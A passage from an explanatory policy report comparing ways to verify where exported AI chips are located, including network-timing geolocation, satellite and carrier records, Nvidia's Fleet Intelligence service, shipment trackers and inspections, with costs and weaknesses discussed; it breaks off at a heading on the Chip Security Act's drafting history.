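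This is a good answer to the objection about new hardware, but only for methods that don't need any. It would also cover address lookup, but not methods that need a satellite receiver, a Wi-Fi radio or a modem, so Hoefer's warning about added parts still applies to most forms of asset-reported and topology-based geolocation.

Hoefer's concern about exposing sensitive sites applies to any reporting, though much less to reporting a country than to reporting exact coordinates. Because the bill covers exported chips, the sites would be outside the United States. Many would be commercial data centres with known addresses, but a foreign defence ministry might reasonably refuse to disclose even how many chips it had.

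The software can also have bugs, and somebody has to protect the servers that collect its reports. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says critics worry that attackers could exploit a "call home" feature for surveillance or sabotage. CAIS Action Fund points out that operators already collect data on each chip's temperature and power use, so one more measurement seems minor. But many customers may object more to a foreign government's ability to demand the measurement than to the measurement itself.

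Several industry groups make that argument about trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that unproven features could undermine confidence in American chips. TechNet, another trade association, raises concerns about data sovereignty, meaning a country's control over data within its borders. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council predicts in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". Flynn accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations but objects to the government requiring it, an objection that would still apply if the radio were removed.

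Supporters say the bill doesn't require a kill switch, a feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund says the bill forbids one, but the sentence it quotes shows only that the bill doesn't require one. Customers may also worry about later laws. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify an operating licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Requiring a chip to get permission to connect is much closer to a kill switch than requiring it to report its country.

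### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

Nvidia faced this concern about trust in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned it over possible backdoors, or hidden ways into a system, in its H20, a less powerful AI chip designed for China. Nvidia had just regained US permission to sell the chip. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting evidence.

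The regulator's statement gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at an advisory firm, was sceptical for this reason, according to a news report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025).

*Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns* (Qian, 2025) reported that Nvidia immediately denied that its products had backdoors allowing remote access or control. Nvidia gave a longer answer in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, comparing built-in controls to the Clipper Chip. The US government introduced this encryption device in 1993 with a way for officials to read messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch would likewise be a "permanent flaw beyond user control", but it accepted optional software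 that customers control.

CAIS Action Fund considers the comparison misleading because location software wouldn't decrypt anything or need new hardware. Both sides oppose kill switches and accept some monitoring software, but they disagree over whether a government should be able to require it. Nvidia has since moved away from purely optional software, announcing in late 2026 that specialist AI cloud companies outside the US would have to install its location tool, partly to support BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

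Chinese resistance continued after Nvidia's denial. Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Beijing had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national-security work. Chinese buyers still bought $2.4 billion of Nvidia's licensed data-centre chips in the three months to October 2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported that Nvidia said in November it had stopped shipping those chips to China, but gave no reason.

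The backdoor allegations may have contributed to the decline, but Washington's conditions also made shipments difficult to approve, and China wanted to support its own chip industry. Chandy Ye, a lawyer who works in Hong Kong and mainland China, told AFP that the authorities had been steering technology companies away from Nvidia's H200 since January 2026, according to tv3.lt's *„Nvidia“ stabdo lustų tiekimą Kinijai*. The sales figures therefore can't show how much business a location feature would cost. The H20 episode does show that a proposal can create suspicion before it becomes law, even when the manufacturer denies that its chips have the feature.

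For customers outside China, most of the evidence comes from analogy. CSIS points to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets partly because they worried that the US could control the jets through embedded software. Cost and a wish for independence also influenced them, and a fighter jet's software controls far more than a chip's location reporting would.

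## How do the two compare with timing a chip's replies?

Since 2024, most proposals for locating AI chips have favoured timing the chips' replies rather than using satellites or network records. IAPS recommended this delay-based method in its 2024 report. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls it the most promising method. Nvidia's optional location software also relies on reply delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (2025).

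The main advantage of timing a chip's replies is security. An operator can feed a receiver false signals or send traffic through a proxy, but cannot make a message travel faster than light. Timing is also easier to introduce, because a server already has the necessary network connection and the manufacturer can add the rest with a software update. Satellite positions and cell records both require an antenna. Privacy is a smaller advantage, since a delay gives only a rough location.

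### From a round trip to a distance

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond, which is two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable number to sign, as in ordinary attestation. The chip can't sign it before it arrives, so it can't reply early. If the round trip takes *T* milliseconds, the messages covered at most 200*T* km in total. Half of that was the outward journey, so the chip's distance from the landmark, in kilometres, is at most

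*D* = 200*T* / 2 = 100*T*

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km.

The true distance is nearly always much smaller than *D*, because cables bend, messages wait in router queues and the chip needs time to sign. These can only increase *D*. If signing takes 5 ms, it adds 500 km. The verifier can subtract that time only if it is sure the chip can't sign any faster.

The verifier can rule out a banned territory only if *D* is smaller than the distance from the landmark to that territory. The table gives the longest round-trip time that meets this condition for some of the distances discussed earlier. The last column uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no technology can exceed.

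| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | Hainan | 1,800 km | 18 ms | 12 ms |

A chip in Kuala Lumpur should easily reply to a landmark in the same city within 18 ms. Replying within 1 ms in Gdansk is much harder, because a few slow routers could use up the whole millisecond.

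Internet routes can be so indirect that a delay doesn't help locate a chip. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip of over 200 ms is long enough to reach any of them and can't rule out any location. IAPS found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. In another of its examples, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart.

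A later, undated IAPS memo on putting the method into practice recommends repeating each measurement, typically 20 times, and keeping the fastest. Congestion can only add time, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. A single fast reply is enough to show that the chip is nearby, but slow replies don't show that it is far away, however many there are.

### Several landmarks, and what added delay does

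Timing a chip's reply to one landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle. If the reply takes 3 ms, the chip is within 300 km of the landmark, an area of about 283,000 square kilometres. If a second landmark, 500 km from the first, also gets a reply in 3 ms, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. That region is 100 km wide and about 330 km long, with an area of about 22,500 square kilometres, 8% of a single circle.

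If the operator delays both replies by 2 ms, the radius of each circle grows to 500 km and the overlap to about 307,000 square kilometres. This larger area still contains the original sliver, including the chip's true position. Delaying only one reply enlarges only one circle, which can't exclude the true position either. If the chip is in a banned country, no added delay can remove that country from the result. AI Frontiers notes that heavy delays could make the possible area cover the whole globe, which would itself look suspicious.

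This protection depends on treating each delay as an upper limit on distance. Some systems instead estimate how far away the chip probably is, and delaying selected replies can then shift the estimate, as it did in the experiment by Gill and colleagues. The IAPS memo describes a method between these two. Landmarks time messages to one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region, and the method then sets a distance limit that holds for about 95% of those measurements. This makes the circles smaller and more useful, but a chip whose location is reported honestly will occasionally fall outside one, and an operator with an unusually fast connection has some scope to misreport a chip's location.

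IAPS puts the error of delay-based methods at about 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the landmarks. The memo cites research accurate to about 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similarly accurate in the United States with 450. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports an estimate within 44 km of the true location in its single run. All these errors are far larger than a satellite receiver's. They are comparable to the better results from address databases, but unlike a database, a delay can give a true upper limit on distance.

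The European and American results may not apply to Southeast Asia, where most of the alleged smuggling routes run. According to the memo, some internet providers there send domestic traffic through other countries. If a provider routed messages between Kuala Lumpur and Johor through Hong Kong, a round trip would take at least 50 ms, and a server that really was in Johor would fail the test. A landmark connected directly to the server's own provider would avoid the detour, so the verifier has to choose landmarks by their network connections as well as their location.

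### A server in Tokyo and a server in Shanghai

IAPS illustrates the test with two imaginary purchases and real internet timings. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first, the company installs the chip in Tokyo. Messages between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka take an average of 4.665 ms each way, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka, too close to be in China. Part of North Korea is within that distance, but IAPS considers a reply that fast from there extremely unlikely, given the country's poor connections.

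In the second case, the company resells the chip to a buyer who installs it in Shanghai. The messages now take 24.24 ms each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 km from Osaka. That range includes Shanghai, Tokyo and much of Asia. The verifier can't tell whether the chip is in China, and IAPS concludes that the case deserves an investigation.

The result in this example also depends heavily on the assumed speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's 4.665 ms allows a distance of 1,400 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so the timing cannot rule it out, and an honest company in Tokyo would fail. IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps to more than half of honest chips, based on its experiments with real timings. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem for this company, but protecting every honest company this way would take many more landmarks.

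The timings came from ordinary servers without a signing step, which would have added to both delays, and nobody tried to deceive the landmark. The case study therefore tests the geometry under favourable conditions but does not test the method's security.

### What weakens the method

Timing fails if a message travels faster than the verifier assumes. Radio links, laser links between satellites and hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air, can carry signals faster than glass fibre. IAPS thinks using them would take a lot of effort, partly because converting the signal at each end takes time. It suggests checking the messages' route against providers' records, or assuming that messages travel at the speed of light in a vacuum if the threat becomes serious.

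IAPS also warns about private fibre lines, which avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. Replies over these lines come back sooner than usual for their distance, so a system calibrated on ordinary traffic can place a chip closer than it is. But light travels no faster in private glass fibre than in any other glass fibre, so the line can't beat a limit of 100 km per millisecond of round trip. A stricter limit reduces what an operator gains from a better connection, but it also fails more chips that are where their operators say they are.

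Dishonest landmarks can report a fast reply that never happened. IAPS cites a study in which controlling a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Peiyao Sheng and colleagues, proposes signing the measurements and combining them in a way that tolerates a share of dishonest participants. For a simple export check, a verifier worried about up to two dishonest landmarks could require three landmarks to each rule out the banned country before clearing a chip, since at least one of the three would be honest. However, every chip would then need three landmarks close enough to clear it.

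Like the other methods, timing fails if the chip's key is copied. According to the IAPS memo, most AI chips also can't run the exchange with a landmark themselves, so the server's main processor has to do it for them. If that processor could sign with the AI chip's key, the test would locate the processor instead of the chip. The processor must only pass messages along, so that any distance between it and the chip adds to the delay.

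### A prototype and two estimates of the cost

Delay-based verification already works on real AI chips in a basic form. Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype for Nvidia's H100, whose landmarks ran on Google's cloud, according to Transformer. Neither account gives the prototype's accuracy or describes an attempt to deceive it. The prototype shows that an H100 can sign timed replies and that a verifier could rent landmarks instead of building them.

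Published costs appear to disagree. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. In 2026 Avellar and Grunewald gave less than $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. They credit these figures to the 2024 report, but its calculation was different:

- The 2024 report assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Thirty-six of them would cost at most about $810,000 over three years.
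- Transformer later reported an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to exactly $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

The newer estimate therefore assumes more landmarks and a higher price for each. At the newer price, even 36 landmarks would cost $900,000 a year. The smaller network is meant only to show that chips are outside restricted countries. The larger one has closer to the number of landmarks needed for good accuracy worldwide, which AI Frontiers estimates at fewer than 500.

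The higher figure, $12.5 million a year, is safer for a budget because extra landmarks also help honest chips near borders pass and guard against dishonest landmarks. Spread over a million chips, it comes to $12.50 per chip each year, which is small compared with the price of one H100, which CNAS puts at about $30,000. The cost gap between landmarks and satellite equipment is even wider at a site where the owner would have to put a receiver in every server.

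### Combining timing with a mobile cell

Much of the uncertainty in delay-based geolocation comes from the internet path between the landmark and the chip. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing most of that path with a mobile link. The design combines delay-based geolocation with the carrier records used in topology-based geolocation.

Each approved site would have its own 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier and not by the chips' owner. The manufacturer would put a 5G radio and a cryptographic engine in the same package as the AI chip, so the messages wouldn't pass through the server's software. A check would work as follows:

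1. The verifier sends a challenge through the cell at an unpredictable moment.
2. The chip replies with its identity and the identity of the cell it is using, in an encrypted message that nobody else can forge.
3. The verifier checks that the reply arrived in time.
4. It compares the cell the chip named with the carrier's own record, and uses timing advance to check that the chip is within the cell's radius.
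5. If everything matches, the verifier issues a short permit, called a lease, that lets the chip keep computing.

The time limit has to allow for the slowest honest replies. An operator can exploit the gap between that limit and the fastest honest reply by relaying messages from somewhere else. Each millisecond of this gap, which the paper calls the spread, allows messages to be relayed over 100 km of fibre.

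On ordinary 5G the spread is large because devices take turns transmitting. In the default cell that Rajaraman and colleagues simulated, a turn came only every 10 ms. A relayed reply could arrive several milliseconds late and still be sent in the same turn, which hid the delay. Their design uses a 5G service intended for industrial controls and remote surgery, with a turn every 1.25 ms, which cut the spread among honest replies from 39.28 ms to 2.60 ms. The table gives the share of replies that missed the time limit.

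| Length of fibre relay | Default 5G | 5G CATS |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 0.1% | 98.8% |
| 500 km | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 km | 0.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

With 5G CATS, every reply relayed across 300 km or more failed, whereas on default 5G this happened only from 2,000 km. Over shorter distances, the verifier can count failures across repeated checks. In a replay of the simulated timings, flagging any chip that missed 9 of its last 1,000 checks caught all 20 chips relayed across 100 km, typically after 374 checks, and flagged no honest chips. At 50 km it caught 14 of 20. An operator relaying from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would therefore probably be caught eventually, though not on the first attempt.

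If a single missed check locked a chip permanently, a chip that misses one check in 1,000 would have a 63% chance of locking within its first 1,000 checks. In the replay, permanent locking disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. Leases avoid this because an honest chip that misses a check pauses only until it passes the next one. However, a failure of the cell could stop a whole data centre, and customers who fear a kill switch would probably see the lease as one.

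These results come from a simulation of one chip, 300 m from the mast, in a cell with no other traffic. A real site might have thousands of chips sharing the cell, and Rajaraman and colleagues haven't tested how many it could handle. The simulator also lacked two features that should make the real service faster, but its perfect radio conditions probably made the results look better. Most public networks don't offer this service, and the carrier would have to choose suitable settings. With turns spaced as in a slower configuration, an operator could hide a relay of an estimated 973 km, up from 260 km.

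They didn't simulate the carrier check either, though the design depends on it. The carrier's record forces an operator to send messages through the real cell, with the delay that adds. Without the record, a chip could answer over a direct line, leaving the whole time limit for the relay. A limit of 5.72 ms is enough for about 570 km of fibre, and the 56.40 ms limit on default 5G is enough for 5,640 km, more than twice the distance from Johor to Shenzhen.

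5G CATS builds on PowerCATS, an earlier design that sends timed messages over power lines. Electrical noise and changing loads make power lines poor for precise timing. Rajaraman and colleagues estimate that a verifier can tell an honest chip from an attacker 3,000 km away if the honest chip is within 1,410 km for 5G CATS, or within 291 to 619 km for PowerCATS. These distances don't reliably show which design is better, because the PowerCATS figures come from a formula that ignores queues and the 5G figure comes from a simulation that includes scheduling. Both designs need new hardware in the chip's package, so neither could help with chips that companies have already bought.

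### What each kind of evidence can settle

An operator can't produce a fast reply just by changing what a device reports, so a pass is much more informative than a satellite report from a permitted country. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 chips were diverted. Suppose 90% of the undiverted chips pass the timing test, and 5% of the diverted chips pass because of copied keys or unusually fast links. These rates, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

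| Result | Chance that the chip is diverted |
|---|---|
| Satellite position in a permitted country | 4.0% |
| Satellite position in a banned country | 91% |
| Timing test passed | 0.3% |
| Timing test failed | 33% |

Timing can show that a chip probably hasn't been diverted, which satellite reports do poorly, but most chips that fail the timing test are undiverted ones with slow connections. IAPS fears that half of the undiverted chips could fail if the test uses the speed of light in a vacuum. In that case, a pass would still lower the chance that a chip had been diverted to 0.5%, but a failure would raise it only to 9%.

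Timing also can't provide an address. An unexplained delay of 0.1 ms adds 10 km to the chip's maximum possible distance, so the verifier can't tell a licensed data centre from a warehouse across town. A satellite position gives an inspector a specific building to visit, and if the operator invented the position, the inspector can find out that the chip isn't there. The IAPS memo also suggests using network records to help explain a slow reply before anybody opens an investigation. A carrier's record adds third-party evidence that the operator doesn't control, which neither timing nor a satellite receiver offers.

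The methods can also make up for each other's weaknesses near borders. Where timing alone is too coarse, such as at a data centre in Gdansk, the memo proposes adding authenticated satellite signals. The antenna could still be far from the chip, but a timed exchange between a sealed receiver and the chip would limit that distance. A round trip of 0.1 ms would put the receiver and chip within 10 km of each other, close enough to rule out Kaliningrad if the seal was intact and the receiver's signals were genuine and local.

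## What could be deployed now, and what would have to be built?

A verifier could start looking up internet addresses today, and could time chips' replies after a software update. Satellite positions and mobile records both need equipment that AI servers don't normally have. None of these methods can locate a chip stored in a crate or a warehouse, because it has no power.

The table shows what each method would need in four situations. "Works now" means only that a verifier can get the evidence, not that the evidence would be reliable if the operator were dishonest.

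| Method | Chips already installed | Chips sold next year | Chips in transit or storage | Data centres cut off from the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | Server add-on and antenna | Factory-fitted add-on, plus an antenna on site | Separate tracker only | Server add-on, antenna and a way to get reports out |
| Internet address | Works now, but needs a software update to link the address to a chip | Preinstalled software | Doesn't work | Doesn't work |
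| Wi-Fi or cells reported by the device | Server add-on | Factory-fitted add-on | Separate tracker only | Server add-on and a way to get reports out |
| Carrier's own record | Modem, SIM card and the carrier's help | The same, with a factory-fitted modem | Separate tracker only | Only if the owner allows a modem |
| Timing | Software update | Preinstalled software | Doesn't work | Only with a landmark inside the site |

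### A phone feature is not yet a server feature

Chip location verification is less ready than El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) suggests by comparing it to Find My, Apple's service for locating phones and earphones. An AI server typically lacks the battery, satellite receiver, Wi-Fi radio and modem that a phone already has. It also sits in a metal rack, and its owner may want to hide it, whereas a phone's owner usually wants to find it.

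The parts are cheap and well tested, but a server builder would still have to find room for them, shield them from the server's radio noise and connect them securely to the chip's key. A modem would also need approval from the telecoms regulator in each destination country.

Nvidia's chips don't have a positioning receiver. The company says its monitoring service uses no hardware tracking technology, according to Converge Digest. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing The Register, also reports that Nvidia checks locations with software and keys built into the chips, without a GPS device on each board. No other manufacturer appears to make an AI chip or server with a receiver or radio for determining location, though nobody seems to have surveyed them all. The nearest equivalent is a plug-in timing card like Meta's, which has a satellite receiver but is meant for setting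 clocks.

### Chips already installed

The security firm Lava has already used IP address lookup to search for AI chips in China. In October 2026 it looked for Nvidia monitoring tools that operators had left open to the internet, which revealed each chip's model name and unique identifier without a password. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava found more than 12,000 chips at just over 2,000 IP addresses worldwide. IP location databases placed 4,724 of the chips in China, including 32 B300s, a recent model that is subject to strict export licensing.

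Lava warned that a proxy or VPN could make chips elsewhere appear to be in China, and that its findings didn't establish any export violation. The identifiers were also unsigned, so somebody could have invented them. Unlike most available methods, the search didn't need the operators' cooperation. But it finds only careless operators, because putting the monitoring tool behind a firewall keeps it out of the results.

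A signed reply would link an address to a particular chip, but the operator would have to install software to send it. The operator would also have to install software for timing, and AI Frontiers says a firmware update would be enough. Avellar and Grunewald list timing among the checks that could be in place in about a year. They classify it as novel, meaning nobody currently uses it to verify export controls. Their list includes neither satellite positioning nor any topology-based method.

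Adding satellite receivers to installed servers would be slow, but the lost computing time need not cost much. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and fitting a card takes each server out of use for two hours. The owner loses 20,000 chip-hours, worth $60,000 if chips rent for $3 an hour, while the servers cost about $250 million. The receivers, antennas and labour would cost extra. A bigger obstacle is that technicians need the operator's cooperation to get in, and a company that has already sent its servers to Shenzhen will not cooperate.

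### What Nvidia's fleet software does

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a location system already running on AI chips at scale. In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described a location feature that Nvidia had demonstrated privately but not released. Nvidia announced an opt-in monitoring service for customers to install themselves at about the same time. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service became generally available in May 2026 and covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November.

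The service works as follows:

1. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server.
2. The agent reads the chips' power use, temperature, workload, errors and configuration, along with network delays. It can't change any settings.
3. It sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. CafeF reports that a key in the chip's hardware signs them.
4. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, which TechSpot says can show all the company's chips worldwide, one site or a single machine.

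Most of these readings, such as chip temperature, don't help locate a chip. The useful reading for that is network delay, which EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also names as a basis for judging where chips are. Fleet Intelligence is therefore a form of delay-based geolocation, and its wider use doesn't show that satellite or topology-based methods are ready.

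TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It matters whether the software treats a delay as a strict limit on distance or uses it to estimate the most likely location, because an operator can sometimes shift an estimate by adding delay.

The software supports Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. TecnoAndroid reports that the software offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer two. Hopper chips can sign timed replies, as the H100 prototype showed, so Nvidia could probably close this gap with an update. Until then, reports from Hopper servers are easier to fake. Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that customers can audit it, and a dishonest operator could alter that code to report chips that aren't there. A false report of newer chips would fail attestation.

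Customers choose whether to install the agent, so the service mostly covers companies with little to hide. A chip's absence from the dashboard is uninformative, because its owner may have declined to install the agent. Nvidia's decision to require the tool at specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States (neoclouds) changes this for those customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling and diversion.

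A neocloud could evade the requirement by installing the agent on the servers it keeps but not on those it resells. To detect this, Nvidia would have to compare the chips that report with its sales records. If a company had bought 1,000 servers and only 900 appeared, Nvidia could ask about the other 100. This would be harder if a distributor or reseller had made the final sale. The requirement also may not cover a shell company that never offers cloud services.

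Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed penalties for noncompliance. Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery. So far 100,000 chips are covered across Nvidia's participating customers, fewer than the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

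### Chips sold next year

New chips are easier to cover because the manufacturer and server builder can prepare them before they leave the factory. The builder could install the location software, check that the chip's key works and enter the chip in a registry. The first report from the data centre would then confirm delivery. If Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of about a year is right, timing could be ready for some of next year's sales, though probably not from January.

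A server builder could also fit a satellite receiver on a plug-in card, ideally one that could later be updated to work with Galileo's Signal Authentication Service, due in early 2027. But the factory can't install the antenna on the customer's roof, so a server could arrive with a working receiver and still have no signal.

The same is true of a factory-fitted modem, which would need coverage at the site and a carrier willing to share its records. The format for those records is also unfinished. An IETF draft includes a way to make a mobile operator's location evidence part of a server's attestation, but it isn't yet a standard. A verifier could agree on a private format with one carrier sooner, but would have to repeat the work for the next carrier.

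Putting a receiver or modem inside the chip's package would take longer, because new AI chips typically take several years to design, test and manufacture. Designs for chips going on sale next year are largely settled, which rules out 5G CATS and any in-package satellite receiver for those chips. A plug-in card is the realistic option, but it gives weaker evidence because somebody can move it to another server.

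### Chips in crates and warehouses

US authorities already track some chips in transit by secretly placing trackers in shipments they consider at high risk of diversion to China, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried in Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters that it covers only selected shipments under investigation. Reason (2025) adds that Reuters couldn't determine how common the practice is or which agencies take part, though it named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possible participants.

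Trackers of this kind usually calculate their position from satellite signals and send it over a mobile network. They are a working example of asset-reported geolocation, but they report their own position rather than the chip's. Each tracker has its own battery, receiver and modem, so it works while the chip is switched off.

A tracker in the packaging follows the crate. If somebody unpacks the servers in Penang, sends them to China and leaves the crate behind, the tracker will still report Penang. A tracker hidden inside a server is better, but it follows the server's case, and a smuggler can take out the chips. The tracker can't check by itself whether they are still there, because a chip without power can't sign a message to prove its presence. An inspector could seal the tracker to the chip's board, but would have to return to see whether the seal was intact.

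Trackers are also useful largely because they are secret. A smuggler who doesn't know about the device may carry it to the buyer, and its record can then help prosecutors build a case. If every exported server had to contain a tracker, smugglers would know to look for it. They could remove it and leave it in an authorised warehouse, perhaps next to replica servers like those in the March 2026 indictment. Success in a few covert investigations therefore doesn't show how well a universal system would work.

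A tracker's signals can also be forged. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* reports that thieves who steal data-centre equipment in transit already spoof GPS signals. A steel shipping container can block the genuine signals, though the tracker can report again when somebody opens the door.

Battery life limits how long a tracker can be useful. A tracker with a 20 watt-hour battery, slightly larger than a typical phone's, could send 2,000 reports if each used 0.01 watt-hours. That is enough for one report an hour for 83 days or one a day for more than five years, not counting the power the tracker uses while idle. Hourly reports would cover most deliveries, and daily reports could follow a server through years of storage, though somebody would probably have unpacked the server by then.

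For most shipments, the practical check is still paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the export licence with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's records of what it received. They warn that people can forge these documents. They also propose asking owners at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. This works even if the chips are in storage, because somebody can examine them when they arrive.

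The deadline matters most in a return request. If a company has sent 900 of its 1,000 chips to China, a random request has a 90% chance of naming one of them. The company then passes only if it can get that chip back in time. A two-day deadline would make that difficult, but an honest owner would also struggle to remove a chip from a working server and get it through customs in two days.

### Data centres without an internet connection

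An isolated data centre has power, so its chips can sign messages, but the messages can't reach the verifier. Address lookup fails because the servers have no connection to the public internet.

A GPS receiver with a roof antenna can still calculate its position without downloading anything, because the satellites broadcast their own orbits every 30 seconds. Sending the result is harder. Some isolated sites use a data diode, a device that lets data out but not in. It would let position reports out but block the verifier's unpredictable numbers. An employee could carry those numbers in on a drive once a week, but each signed reply would then show only that the chip had answered at some point in that week.

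Carrying messages by hand is too slow for ordinary timing. An inspector could leave a sealed landmark inside the building, with its own clock and signing key. The landmark would time the chips' replies, sign the results and store them until the next visit. The results would show that the chips had stayed near the landmark, but the inspector would still have to confirm that nobody had moved it. With quarterly visits, a diversion could go undetected for three months.

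For isolated sites, the Center for AI Safety suggests periodic on-site audits, which may be simpler. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Notice could also give an operator time to bring in borrowed chips.

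An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. If a fraction *p* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing from a 10,000-chip site, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. The inspector has to choose the chips from the registry, not from a list the operator provides, and confirm their identity by attestation. The same calculation applies to a warehouse, but somebody would have to plug in the sampled servers first.

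### How CSET rates the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, is the broadest published comparison of these options. It evaluates five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. It divides geolocation into GPS-based methods, topology-based methods and ping-based methods, which time a chip's replies.

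Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable to qualify, and that only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. GPS-based methods, topology-based methods, mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory tools all failed on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

| Method | CSET's overall rating | Main reason |
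|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Qualifies | Meets all four criteria |
| Timing | Qualifies | Meets all four criteria |
| GPS-based | Does not qualify | Not secure enough |
| Topology-based | Does not qualify | Not secure enough |
| Mail-in or video inspection | Does not qualify | Not secure enough |
| Inventory management tools | Does not qualify | Not secure enough |

The security rating is justified for an ordinary satellite receiver or an address lookup, but less so for a carrier's record, which the operator can't edit. CSET describes topology-based methods as estimating a chip's location from the networks it connects to. That could include both address lookups and carrier records, so rating them separately would be more useful.

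CSET also seems to disagree with Avellar and Grunewald about inspecting returned chips. CSET rejects mail-in inspections on security grounds, while Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests as highly effective. They may be assuming different amounts of notice. If the deadline were long, a smuggler could retrieve the requested chip in time, and CSET's objection would be strong.

CSET then compared the cost of the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably combine a timing system with a small number of inspections. The comparison covered only inspections and timing, so it doesn't show whether adding a cheap address lookup would catch more smugglers.

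Even the preferred geolocation method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET estimate reported by Voltgrid News. That is just precise enough to distinguish a chip in Gdansk from one in Kaliningrad.

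## Could either method, or both, support a legal mandate?

By early December 2026, Congress was close to legally requiring checks on where exported AI chips are, but the Chip Security Act was not yet law. A June 2026 version of the bill names timing and on-site audits as ways to comply. Satellite positions and network evidence would count only if the Secretary of Commerce found them convincing enough.

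### How the bill changed

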